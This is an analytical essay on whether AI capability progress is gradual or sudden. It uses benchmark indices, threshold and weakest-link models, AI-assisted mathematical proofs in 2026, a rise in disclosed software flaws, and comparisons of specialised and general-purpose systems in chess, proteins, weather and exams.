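The critique doesn't affect the order of the models, since stretching or squeezing the scale can't make GPT-4 better than o1. It also doesn't affect lengths of time that depend only on which model first reached a given level. No model without reasoning matched o1-mini's score until GPT-4.5, five and a half months later, and GPT-4 stayed at the top for a year. Both periods are the same on any scale that keeps the order. The months-ahead figures in the table are less reliable because they depend on extending a straight line, which may not be straight on another scale. A short lead also doesn't rule out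 a jump, since rivals can copy a new method within months, as they did with reasoning models.

The evidence still supports a jump in late 2024, but a narrower one. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its ordinary model V3 in December 2024 and a reasoning model built on it, R1, less than four weeks later. R1 scored 6.6 points higher on the ECI, about a year of progress at the slower rate. Reasoning training clearly produced a sudden gain on the kinds of tests in the index, but how much general ability improved depends on how well those tests represent it. The change in the rate of progress is less certain than the jump, because measuring it requires comparing score gaps between models tested on different generations of benchmarks.

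For broad questions, Lewis prefers concrete outcomes such as revenue, employment or security incidents. An outside standard of work has the same advantage, because whether a model meets it doesn't depend on how a scale spaces its points. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

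## Can steady progress on many abilities produce sudden results?

A model's work either meets or falls short of a standard like the one Epoch AI sets for its employees. A model can therefore improve for years without meeting the standard, then meet it after one more ordinary improvement. This happens most easily when a job needs several abilities at once, since one weak ability can spoil the result.

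### The weakest link

Suppose a job needs five abilities, each at level 100. An AI system starts at 95, 90, 85, 80 and 60, and each ability improves by 10 points a year.

| Year | Levels | Average | Abilities at 100 or above | Can the system do the job alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95, 90, 85, 80, 60 | 82 | 0 | No |
| 1 | 105, 100, 95, 90, 70 | 92 | 2 | No |
| 2 | 115, 110, 105, 100, 80 | 102 | 4 | No |
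| 3 | 125, 120, 115, 110, 90 | 112 | 4 | No |
| 4 | 135, 130, 125, 120, 100 | 122 | 5 | Yes |

Progress doesn't speed up on any ability, but the system can't do the job until year four. By then it is 20 to 35 points above the required level on the other four abilities, so the first system that can replace a worker is already much better than it needs to be at most of the work. The average passes 100 two years before the system can do the job, so it predicts the date poorly.

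The ability that takes longest to reach the bar sets the date:

years until the system can do the job = the largest value of (100 − level) ÷ yearly gain

For the five abilities, this gives 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 4 years. Doubling the pace of the weakest ability would halve the wait, but doubling the pace of the other four would not shorten it. A forecaster therefore needs to know which ability is holding the system back, how fast it is improving, and how good it has to be. For the first planes to cross the Atlantic, that ability was range, and the required range was known from the width of the ocean.

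In many jobs, a weak ability makes failure likely but not certain. If a task has five steps that succeed or fail independently, and all must succeed, the overall chance of success is the product of the five steps' chances. With four steps at 99% and one at 10%, it is 0.99⁴ × 0.10, or about 10%. Raising the weak step to 90% raises the overall chance to 86%, although the average across the five steps rises only from 81% to 97%. Perfecting one of the strong steps instead would add about a tenth of a percentage point.

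This rise can be gradual. The overall success rate stays at 96% of the weak step's own rate, so if that step takes eight years to improve, the overall rate does too. The rise surprises only people who were tracking the average. In the earlier ten-step example, by contrast, the overall success rate rose sharply near the end because all ten steps improved together.

### When people and machines share the work

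AI Impacts considers a version of this argument that it calls "uneven skills". For example, self-driving cars might be far better than people at noticing bicycles by the time they are safe enough in all conditions to be allowed on the road. Bicycle safety could then jump when the cars become common. Similarly, the first AI system to match people across a wide range of work might be far ahead of them on most of it.

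AI Impacts has two replies. First, the effect should appear whenever one kind of process replaces another, which happens often, yet large jumps are rare. Second, replacement seldom has to happen all at once, because people can use a machine's strengths while supplying what it lacks. Drivers already use computers to navigate, so self-driving cars won't cause a jump in how well cars navigate.

In the five-ability example, suppose each ability covers a separate fifth of the job. A worker could give the machine two parts in year one, two more in year two and the last in year four. The machine's share of the work would rise from zero to 40%, then 80%, then 100%, which is much more gradual than a switch from "no" to "yes".

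The second reply fails when people can't separate what the machine does well from the rest of the job. AI Impacts gives the example of a computer that reacts quickly but can't drive safely. A person who is still steering can't make use of the computer's quick reactions.

The speed of office work can jump in the same way. Suppose each of the five parts takes a person two hours and the machine one minute. When the machine does four parts, the job takes 2 hours and 4 minutes, nearly all of it spent waiting for the person. When it can do the fifth as well, the job takes 5 minutes, which is about 25 times faster. The amount of human work fell in steps over four years, but most of the proportional gain in speed came with the last step.

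AI Impacts also discusses cases where passing a threshold is very valuable. If guns became a hundred times more useful once bullets exceeded 500 metres a second, manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed might jump without a jump in value for money, because the guns would cost so much more. AI Impacts calls this a theoretical argument and doesn't know how well the evidence supports it. If it holds for AI, developers who badly want a particular result will get it at great expense, long before it is cheap enough for ordinary use.

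### Mathematics before and after May 2026

Mathematics is a good place to look for these effects because a theorem is either proved or not. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (April 2026) described a field in which AI was already useful but had produced no outstanding result. In early 2025, mathematicians tried Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It slightly improved the best known solution to 23 and matched it on 36. In February 2026, AI models solved more than half of the ten research-level questions in First Proof, a week-long challenge.

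Mathematicians were also sharing work with AI models. In October 2025 Ernest Ryu, then at UCLA, used ChatGPT on a 42-year-old open question about an optimisation method. The model worked fast but kept producing wrong proofs. Some of the steps in them were correct and looked useful, so Ryu checked each attempt, kept those steps and put them into the next prompt. He proved a simplified version in about 12 hours of work over three days, and the full result a few days later.

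Then the famous problems began to fall:

| Date in 2026 | Problem | Outcome | Who |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Unit distance conjecture | Disproved | OpenAI, with an internal model |
| 20 July | Jacobian conjecture, in three or more dimensions | Disproved | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, with Claude Fable |
| 8 September | Navier–Stokes problem | Solved | OpenAI, with 10,000 AI agents |
| October and November | Exponent of matrix multiplication | Exactly 9/4 | OpenAI |
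| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis | Proved | Alpöge, with Claude |
| 4 December | Smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture | Disproved | OpenAI, with an internal model |

The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs among n points on a flat surface that can be exactly one unit apart. In 1946 Paul Erdős found arrangements with about n^(1 + C ÷ log log n) pairs, where C is a constant, and conjectured that nobody could do essentially better. The extra part of his exponent, C ÷ log log n, shrinks towards zero as n grows. OpenAI (2026) reported arrangements where the extra part stays fixed, and Will Sawin of Princeton showed that it can be 0.014. OpenAI's model used known ideas from algebraic number theory that nobody had expected to matter for this problem. Mathematicians had written many papers on the problem with little improvement, according to the blog Computational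 Complexity (2026). AI Impacts' formula can't measure the size of this jump because it divides by the past rate of progress, and the best arrangement had barely changed since 1946.

The Jacobian conjecture concerns formulas that turn one set of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. According to the conjecture, any such formula that is reversible close to every point is reversible everywhere. The counterexample is a formula in three variables that gives the same answer for three different inputs. Checking it takes a brief calculation, as the mathematician Terence Tao notes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new. Finding it was much harder, because about 1,300 terms had to cancel, while a typical polynomial of that degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao thinks a brute-force search would have been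 very unlikely to succeed. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz confirmed the formula with a proof-checking program in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026). The conjecture is still open in two dimensions.

One counterexample was also enough for the Poincaré problem, which asks whether every space with the continuous shape of a four-dimensional sphere is also smoothly equivalent to it. Smooth equivalence is stricter because the inverse must be smooth too. For example, y = x³ is smooth and has a continuous inverse, but that inverse has a vertical tangent at zero, so it isn't smooth there. OpenAI's model constructed a sphere for which every continuous matching with the ordinary sphere fails to be smooth in at least one direction. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that a proof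 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, confirmed this counterexample. OpenAI also argues in its six papers that there are infinitely many such spheres, but the Lean proof does not cover that claim.

### Why the results came in a burst

A long proof is like the ten-step task with many more steps. If a proof has 1,000 steps, raising a model's accuracy on each from 99.9% to 99.99% raises its chance of getting the whole proof right from 37% to 90%. Models can go back and fix mistakes, so the real change should be less sudden. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto told Scientific American, in *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, that AI systems can pursue difficult lines of argument for longer than mathematicians without getting overwhelmed.

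Open problems also form a backlog. People have already solved most of the easier ones, so a system below the level of the best mathematicians can solve few of the rest, except those nobody has bothered with. Suppose 1,000 open problems have difficulties spread evenly from 100 to 150, and an AI's ability starts at 80 on the same scale and rises by 10 a year. The AI solves none for two years, then 200 a year for five years, even though its ability improves at a constant rate.

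The effort put into problems rose along with the models' skill. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI directed 10,000 autonomous agents at the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. If a single attempt has a 1-in-10,000 chance of success, 10,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. Agents built on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real benefit is probably smaller. Still, a first success can come while the success rate per attempt is very low. After the unit distance result, OpenAI measured how often its models could solve that problem with different amounts of compute. Such a success rate can rise smoothly for a long time before anyone announces a theorem.

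Publication dates can also make progress look more sudden. Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that OpenAI released 706 significant results at once in October, an event mathematicians now call "The Drop". These results form a spike when plotted by release date, regardless of when the models found them.

Scores on graded tests rose more smoothly. Epoch AI found in an April study that a constant rate of improvement since the first reasoning models fitted its mathematics index well. GPT-6 Astra made a solid gain on FrontierMath Tier 4, but it was far smaller than the change from settling no famous conjectures to settling several.

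This comparison supports the threshold explanation, but it doesn't rule out that a real acceleration in mathematical ability during 2026 added to the burst. A test on which the best model scores 97.6% leaves almost no room for a large improvement to show. OpenAI also used unreleased models for several of its results, and those models may be more capable than the public scores suggest.

### Two records with a scale

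Some mathematical problems have a numerical record that can improve a little at a time. One example is the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how quickly the work of multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers grows as n increases. The school method takes about n³ steps. Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024) describes the long effort to bring the exponent down towards 2, the lowest conceivable value. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026) reports that OpenAI published a method with exponent 2.25 in October and proved in November that no method can have a lower one.

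The size of this jump depends almost entirely on which years are used to set the expected pace. Volker Strassen first beat the school method in 1969, and by 2024 the exponent was down to about 2.371. At the average pace over those 55 years, OpenAI's method came about nine years early. But most of the earlier progress came before 1990, when the exponent was already about 2.3755, and at the slower pace since then, the method came nearly a thousand years early.

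A forecaster in 2025 would have used something closer to the recent pace. But that pace mostly reflects one family of techniques, and Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) had already reported that the method behind decades of improvements had reached its limit. Extending that trend would have predicted the remaining gains from the old method but nothing about a better one.

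AI has sped up the search for elliptic curves of high rank without finding a new method. These curves are equations of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, and a curve's rank is the number of independent starting points needed to generate all its solutions in fractions. Noam Elkies of Harvard found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and he and Zev Klagsbrun reached 29 in 2024. In August 2026, Alpöge and the systems engineer Ava Howell announced curves of rank at least 30 and 31, found with an internal version of Claude. Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* that finding these two curves took only a few days and a relatively simple prompt.

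By November the record was 32. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes a search of roughly 10 billion billion curves that had found only three of rank at least 32. All the new record curves came from a technique that Elkies introduced in 2006, although the amateur number theorist Samuel Li has found more surfaces on which it works well. Lewis Combes, who helped find one of those three curves, had half-expected a new record every week after the first AI results. Records stopped coming that fast, and he sees no sign that any person or machine has a method for reaching arbitrarily high ranks.

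At one extra rank every 18 years, going from 29 to 32 should have taken 54 years. It took about two, which is a jump of roughly 52 years, but the jump isn't robust because the trend is based on a single step. In the weakest-link model, AI greatly increased the amount of searching, which quickly added three ranks, and then the supply of new ideas became the limit.

### How much of this could people have predicted?

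Some mathematicians foresaw the general direction of progress. In April 2026 Ryu, who had by then joined OpenAI, predicted that two or three more model releases over about a year would bring substantial AI-assisted discoveries. The unit distance disproof came five weeks later. In a companion paper, the mathematician Thomas Bloom expected similar successes in many other areas over the following months and years. Both based their forecasts on what the models could already do, and the forecasts held up well.

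Forecasts for particular problems did much worse. On the prediction site Metaculus, forecasters in *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) gave a median date of August 2035 for an AI working independently to solve a Millennium Prize Problem. That question also requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal, a stricter test than the announcement of a proof. *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, posted by the user isinlor (2020), drew a more favourable estimate of 38%, and the answer turned out to be yes.

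The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, was the biggest surprise. In August 2026, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that neither people nor AI had made progress on it. Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. According to Williams, superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) gave a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. One event can't refute a 10% forecast, but Tao and the prediction markets also thought an early solution was unlikely.

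The Riemann proof is an imperfect measure of AI's ability, however. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Williams also reports that, months earlier, another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, had shared a 900-page draft proof written without AI. Experts are still checking that draft, but if it is correct, a person could also solve the problem without AI.

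These forecasts went wrong partly because nobody knew how hard the problems were. A mathematician in 2025 could follow the growth in models' skill, but couldn't tell whether an unsolved problem needed a clever combination of known tools or a whole new field. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American that the unit distance model had invented nothing fundamentally new. No one could have known that existing tools were enough before the model succeeded.

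The weakest-link model is also a reason to be cautious about applying these results to other work. Williams suggests that an AI model might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. For most jobs, AI's weakest relevant ability isn't mathematical reasoning, so even a very large advance in it may not bring those jobs closer to automation.

### A surge in disclosed software flaws

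Disclosures of serious software flaws also jumped. Epoch AI counted about 1,500 flaws of high or critical severity that 21 notable organisations disclosed in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before the release of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced in April that the model could find software flaws on its own. Partners in its Project Glasswing were already using it to find and fix flaws before the public could use it.

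The evidence for AI's role is mainly the timing, and Epoch AI says only that AI appears to be finding flaws at scale. Even if AI caused the rise, such a large rise doesn't require an equally large leap in ability. On the ECI, Mythos Preview was only about three months ahead of the industry's trend. Suppose reporting a serious flaw takes three steps: spotting suspicious code, working out how an attacker could reach it, and showing that the attack works. If a model's success rate on each step rises from 60% to 90%, its overall success rate more than triples, from 22% to 73%.

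Like mathematics, old software has a backlog. Programmers have left flaws in their code for decades, and human reviewers have had time to find only some of them. A tool that can find more of them with little effort will uncover years of accumulated mistakes in its first months of use. Giving it to many organisations at about the same time concentrates the disclosures further, as does the common practice of keeping a flaw private until a fix is ready.

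The monthly counts up to the spring gave no sign of the rise in June. Anthropic's announcement gave the public about two months' notice that a rise was likely, and the Glasswing partners knew earlier because they could see what the model was finding in their own code. To predict the size of the rise, a forecaster would also have needed to know how many flaws there were, how many organisations had access to the model, and how long their repairs would take, none of which benchmark scores measure.

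## Where do specialised systems beat general ones, and for how long?

Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, though its best-known results are in computer security. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that the model and one researcher had found a weakness in HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures meant to withstand quantum computers. The weakness effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Experts had reviewed the scheme for two years without finding it, and the work took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, before anyone had deployed it.

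General-purpose models still lose badly at chess to a free program that runs on a phone. In several fields where researchers have measured both kinds of system, specialised systems have kept their lead for anywhere from a few months to decades.

### Chess

Chess programs, called engines, have been stronger than the best people since about the time of Deep Blue. Stockfish, the leading one, has a rating of about 3650 on the main list for engines. Language models play on other lists, and an Elo rating only measures strength against players on the same list. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, put both kinds of system on one scale, tied to ratings on the chess site Lichess. Their table includes Leela, a specialised chess network, whose rating Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine*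 (2026) also reports:

| Player | Rating |
|---|---|
| Leela, a specialised chess network | 2987 |
| Median grandmaster | 2730 |
| Median FIDE Master (a lower title) | 2470 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 |

The rating gap predicts the share of points a player should win:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−gap ÷ 400))

Leela's 786-point rating lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro means it should score about 99 points in every 100 games. Leela has only 240 million parameters and can play at close to superhuman strength without searching through future moves.

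Newer general-purpose models have not closed the gap. ChessBenchLLM's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* puts the best of them, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon of November 2026, at 2243. That rating comes from 13 games, so the true figure could be from about 2040 to 2450. GPT-6 Astra is rated 1996 and Claude Fable 5.2 is rated 1867. The two lists' ratings for GPT-5.6 Sol differ by nearly 500 points, so small differences between language models mean little, but even an error that large would leave all of them well behind Leela.

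Language models have still improved a great deal. The strongest model in *LLM CHESS* (2025), OpenAI's o3, had a rating of about 758. ChessBenchLLM gives o3 a more generous 1334, which is still 900 points below Gemini 4 Carbon. But progress has been erratic. These are OpenAI's models on that list, all at the high reasoning setting:

| Model | Release | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 1072 |
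| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 1148 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 378 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 1587 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 1996 |

A program that plays random moves has a rating of 400 on the list, so GPT-5.5 was no better than random, and the fall from GPT-5.4 is far larger than the margins of error. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, from September 2023, has a rating of 1643. No general-purpose model on the list had a higher rating until Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, although models had become much better at almost everything else by then.

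The most likely explanation is the amount of chess in each model's training data, which developers don't publish. The design of language models doesn't prevent them from playing well. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) describes a model from Meta's Llama family, trained on chess, that reached an estimated rating of 2630, compared with about 1750 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. In Epoch AI's terms, chess looks like a contingent ability, which improves when someone works on it and can get worse while other abilities improve.

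### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

In the board game Go, a more general program overtook a specialised one in about two years. In October 2015 AlphaGo, which had learned partly from records of human games, became the first program to beat a professional on a full-sized board without a handicap. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, learned only by playing against itself. After three days of training it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

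Two months later, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, applied nearly the same method to Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Their program, AlphaZero, starts with only the rules. A network looks at a position and produces two things: p, a probability for each possible move, and v, a forecast of the result. A search then tries out many continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly and moves that it has not yet tried much. How often the search chose each move gives a second set of probabilities, π, which is usually better than p because it comes from looking ahead. When the game ends with result z (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss), training adjusts the weights to reduce

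error = (z − v)² − π · log p + c × (size of the weights)²

The first term improves the forecast, the second brings the network's moves closer to the search's, and the third keeps the weights small. The improved network then guides a better search, which supplies better targets for the next round.

| Game | Opponent | Result over 100 games | Implied Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws | About 100 |
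| Shogi | Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses | About 400 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero after three days' training | 60 wins, 40 losses | About 70 |

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training and Elmo after less than two, though it trained on thousands of chips. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, calls AlphaZero the first system to show that a game program can be both general and strong. The training method was general, but Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, so the network that mastered Go could not play chess.

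AI Impacts noted the claim that AlphaZero was a jump but did not investigate it. In chess strength, the jump was small. AlphaZero's lead of 100 Elo points equals a little over two years of progress at about 43 points a year, the ordinary pace on one of the rating lists described earlier. Its lead in shogi would equal about nine years at the same pace, although shogi programs had only recently overtaken human champions and may have been improving faster. The best evidence for a jump is that the number of games one method could play at the highest level rose from one to three. AI Impacts says this counts only if people had already been trying to improve that measure, and it did not check whether they had.

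In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that Go programs went from never seriously challenging a professional to playing far beyond human ability in two years, with a simpler design and without improving their own code. AlphaGo Zero also got stronger without using the Go knowledge humans had built up over centuries. He takes this as evidence against the economist Robin Hanson, who expected progress to depend on accumulated knowledge and on components from many specialised companies.

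Over a longer period, the rise looks less abrupt. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, programs could beat human beginners by 1987 and reached the top human level in 2017, so crossing the human range took about thirty years. Future of Life Institute's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* adds that hardware was critical to AlphaGo's strength, so part of the final rise reflects how much computing power DeepMind was willing to use. Go also has exact rules and an unlimited supply of practice games. Yudkowsky accepts that Go is a closed system, but answers that people had the same rules and still needed centuries to learn what the program learned in days. This is good evidence that ability can rise very fast where a computer can generate its own practice, but much weaker evidence about fields where experience is slow or expensive to collect.

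AlphaZero's lead over specialised chess engines did not last. Stockfish added a neural network in 2020 and dropped its hand-written rules for judging positions in 2023. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) lists ratings for chess with shuffled starting positions, where memorised openings are of little use. Stockfish 18 is rated 4093 and Lc0, an open-source program in the style of AlphaZero, is rated 4080, a difference within the margin of error. Stockfish, the specialised program, caught up by adopting the general method's main idea while keeping its own very fast search.

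### Proteins and the weather

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and finding that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the sequence. It first looks up related proteins in other species. If two positions tend to change together over evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein. The network keeps a table with an entry for every pair of positions and updates it many times, comparing pairs in groups of three so that the implied distances are consistent. A final stage turns the table into coordinates for each atom, and the system feeds its answer back through the network to refine it.

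Every two years, the CASP contest tests programs that predict protein structures, using proteins whose structures are not yet public. It scores them from 0 to 100, roughly by how much of the chain they put in the right place. On the hardest proteins, those with no known relative to copy from, the best score stayed at about 40 or lower for the ten years to 2016. The first AlphaFold raised it to just under 60 in 2018. At CASP14, in 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 87 on the hardest proteins and 92.4 overall.

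Whether AlphaFold 2 was a ten-year jump depends on which earlier years set the trend. From 2006 to 2018, the best score in CASP, the protein structure prediction contest, rose by less than 2 points a year, and by that trend AlphaFold 2 came about 15 years early. But nearly all of that gain came between 2016 and 2018, and at the pace of those two years AlphaFold 2 was only about one year early. The first AlphaFold competed in 2018, so the two versions together look more like a jump than the second does alone. Both estimates are approximate because the proteins differ from contest to contest.

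Even so, Innovation Growth Lab (2025) describes AlphaFold 2's performance as unanticipated. It also notes that the developers released 200 million predicted structures for free. The work won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold's closest competitors are other dedicated structure predictors, so no general-purpose language model has yet overtaken specialised systems at this task.

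In weather forecasting, specialised AI competes with established physics simulations, which divide the atmosphere into a grid and calculate how air, heat and moisture move between the cells. Google DeepMind's GraphCast (2023) instead learned from about four decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. It produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single chip, and was more accurate than the leading European physics model on about 90% of 1,380 measures. GenCast (2024), which produces a range of possible forecasts, beat the equivalent European system on 97% of the measures tested. The European forecasting centre put its own AI model into regular service alongside the physics model in February 2025.

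AI weather models beat physics models on ordinary days, but they still rely on physics because the historical data they learn from combine observations with a physics simulation. In tests published in 2025, physics models also remained better at forecasting record-breaking heat, cold and wind. Physics models apply more broadly because the laws of physics hold even in unprecedented weather, which a network trained on the past has no examples of.

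### Leads that lasted a year or less

In July 2024, Google DeepMind tested two specialised systems on the problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. AlphaProof applied AlphaZero's method to proofs in the proof-checking language Lean, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. Together they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, which is enough for a silver medal and one point short of gold. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas students get two sessions of four and a half hours.

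A year later, an advanced version of Google's Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model each scored 35 points, enough for gold, so the specialised systems' lead had lasted about a year. Both models worked in ordinary language and within the students' time limits. Gemini was somewhat specialised, since Google had given it a collection of good solutions and some general advice on olympiad problems. But it was still a language model, and the later results on famous open problems came mostly from models of the same broad kind.

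A similar lead in medicine was even shorter. In spring 2023, Google's Med-PaLM 2, a language model adapted to medicine, correctly answered 86.5% of the questions in MedQA, which are in the style of the United States medical licensing exam. That November, Microsoft researchers reached 90.2% with GPT-4, a model with no special medical training. They changed only the prompting, showing GPT-4 similar solved questions, having it write out its reasoning, and taking a vote over several attempts with the answer options in different orders. Some of this preparation used medical questions, so it was a form of specialisation, but it took far less computation than training another model. Exam questions are a poor test of the ability to treat patients, so the result mainly concerns written medical knowledge.

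### What protects a lead

| Field | Specialised system | General-purpose rival | How long the lead has lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish, Leela | Gemini, GPT and Claude models | As long as language models have existed |
| Protein structure | AlphaFold 2 and its successors | No language model close | Since 2020 |
| Olympiad mathematics | AlphaProof with AlphaGeometry 2 | Gemini and an OpenAI model | About a year |
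| Medical exam questions | Med-PaLM 2 | GPT-4 | About six months |

Specialised systems held only short leads in fields where people already write down what they know. General-purpose models train on vast amounts of medical and mathematical text, so the developer of a specialised system starts with only a small advantage in data. The lasting leads depend on data that looks nothing like text. AlphaFold's network keeps a separate representation for every pair of amino acids, and Leela's keeps one for each of the 64 squares on a chessboard. A language model has to infer the same relationships from a string of tokens.

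Plentiful data and a clear score made AlphaZero possible, but they help any learning system, so by themselves they don't keep a specialised system ahead for long. Proofs and exam answers are also easy to mark, and developers of general-purpose models can use those marks for reinforcement learning. A specialised system has a lasting advantage when the task also requires an unusual format, or a search that runs far faster than a language model can generate text. In their 2017 chess match, Stockfish examined 70 million positions a second and AlphaZero examined 80,000.

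Speed and cost can keep a specialised system in use even after a general-purpose model has matched it. On ChessBenchLLM, Gemini 3.1 Pro at its high reasoning setting costs almost $4 a game, while Stockfish is free and far stronger. Epoch AI lists Cursor's Tab, which suggests code as a programmer types, among the specialised models that remain prominent. A better suggestion is of little use if it arrives after the programmer has moved on. Users have a good reason to choose a small model if they need one short prediction millions of times a day, but usually not if they need one hard problem solved.

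### General models with specialised parts

A language model can also use a specialised system instead of competing with it. Bhaskar and colleagues built Queen to play chess and explain its moves. They connected the Leela network to a general-purpose language model with about 3 billion parameters, which could then draw on Leela's internal representation of the board as it wrote. They trained the connection with questions about the position, starting with where the pieces stand and moving on to what would happen after several moves.

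Queen was then trained on its own analysis. It generated explanations of the positions after three promising moves, and another model merged them into one explanation of the original position. Queen trained on the result if Stockfish rated the analysis no worse than before. Over seven rounds, Queen's rating rose from 1782 to 2697. That is almost the rating of a typical grandmaster and about 500 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro, though Queen has roughly a thousandth as many parameters as Gemini.

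Nearly all of this strength depends on the specialised part. When Bhaskar and colleagues trained an early version without Leela, giving it the board as text, it lost all 32 games, which their method converts to a rating of 514. This version had not gone through the seven rounds, so Novaknown is wrong to present 514 as what remains of Queen without its engine. A version trained with Leela but without the questions also rated 514, so the language model needed both the chess network and training to read it.

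However, the combined system, Queen, plays 290 points below Leela, because some of what the network encodes is lost when it is put into words. Leela is still the better choice for a user who only wants the best move. Queen's explanations of chess ideas were also weaker than those of GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol, acting as judge, gave Queen's explanations 2.76 out of 5 and its own 3.61. It may favour its own style, but Bhaskar and colleagues agree that Queen sometimes describes tactics that aren't on the board.

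General-purpose models can build specialised systems too. *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026) gives each model one hour to write a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft. The model can run practice games, read reports on them and revise its code. The finished program then competes against programs written by people and by other models. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 effectively tied for the best average results. This works because the language model does the slow design work beforehand, and a small, fast program plays the games in real time.

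### The case for a thousand specialists

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that AI development should aim for specialisation, and that people are not truly general either. Magnus Carlsen, for example, is the best human chess player but a poor one by a computer's standards. Instead of AGI, they propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to outperform humans at any task humans can do and also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills.

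Part of the case for specialised systems rests on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which proves that no learning method is best on every possible problem. The theorem averages over all problems, including countless ones with no pattern, and on that average a specialised method does no better than a general one. The tasks people care about have much in common, such as language, logic and cause and effect, so the theorem doesn't show which kind of system will do better on them.

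Goldfeder and colleagues' more practical argument is that a system that learns many tasks must divide its limited capacity among them, and the tasks can interfere with each other, which researchers call negative transfer. *AGI soon, but Narrow works Better*, an essay on the forum GreaterWrong, similarly predicts that, given equal data and computing power, a thousand different narrow networks will beat one general model at any real business or military objective. It argues that the general model will take longer to train and check, answer more slowly and need thousands of times more computing power.

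A simple model shows what the bet depends on. Suppose a developer has 1,000 units of training effort for 1,000 tasks, and each unit spent on one task is worth s units on every other task:

effective effort per task = 1 + 999 × s

Suppose a training budget of 1,000 units is divided equally among 1,000 tasks, and a general model gains a fraction s of the benefit of each unit used on other tasks. A separate narrow network for each task gets 1 unit. If s is zero, the general model also gets 1 unit per task but costs more to run, so the narrow networks are the better choice. If s is 1%, the general model gets the equivalent of about 11 units on every task. If s is slightly negative, the narrow networks perform better. But a developer who cares about only one task can use all 1,000 units on it. Specialisation therefore makes most sense for a few tasks that are each worth a large budget, and less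 sense for thousands of smaller ones.

The evidence suggests that s varies widely. It is clearly positive among reading and writing tasks, where broad training let language models overtake specialised text systems and then Med-PaLM 2. For chess it has been close to zero at times, as GPT-5.5 shows. AlphaFold, the main example Goldfeder and colleagues use, is one of the best cases for specialists. They also note that some large models use only some of their weights for each input, and they count this as specialisation. If it is, a general-purpose model can have much of the benefit of specialisation, and it no longer follows that people should build a thousand separate systems.

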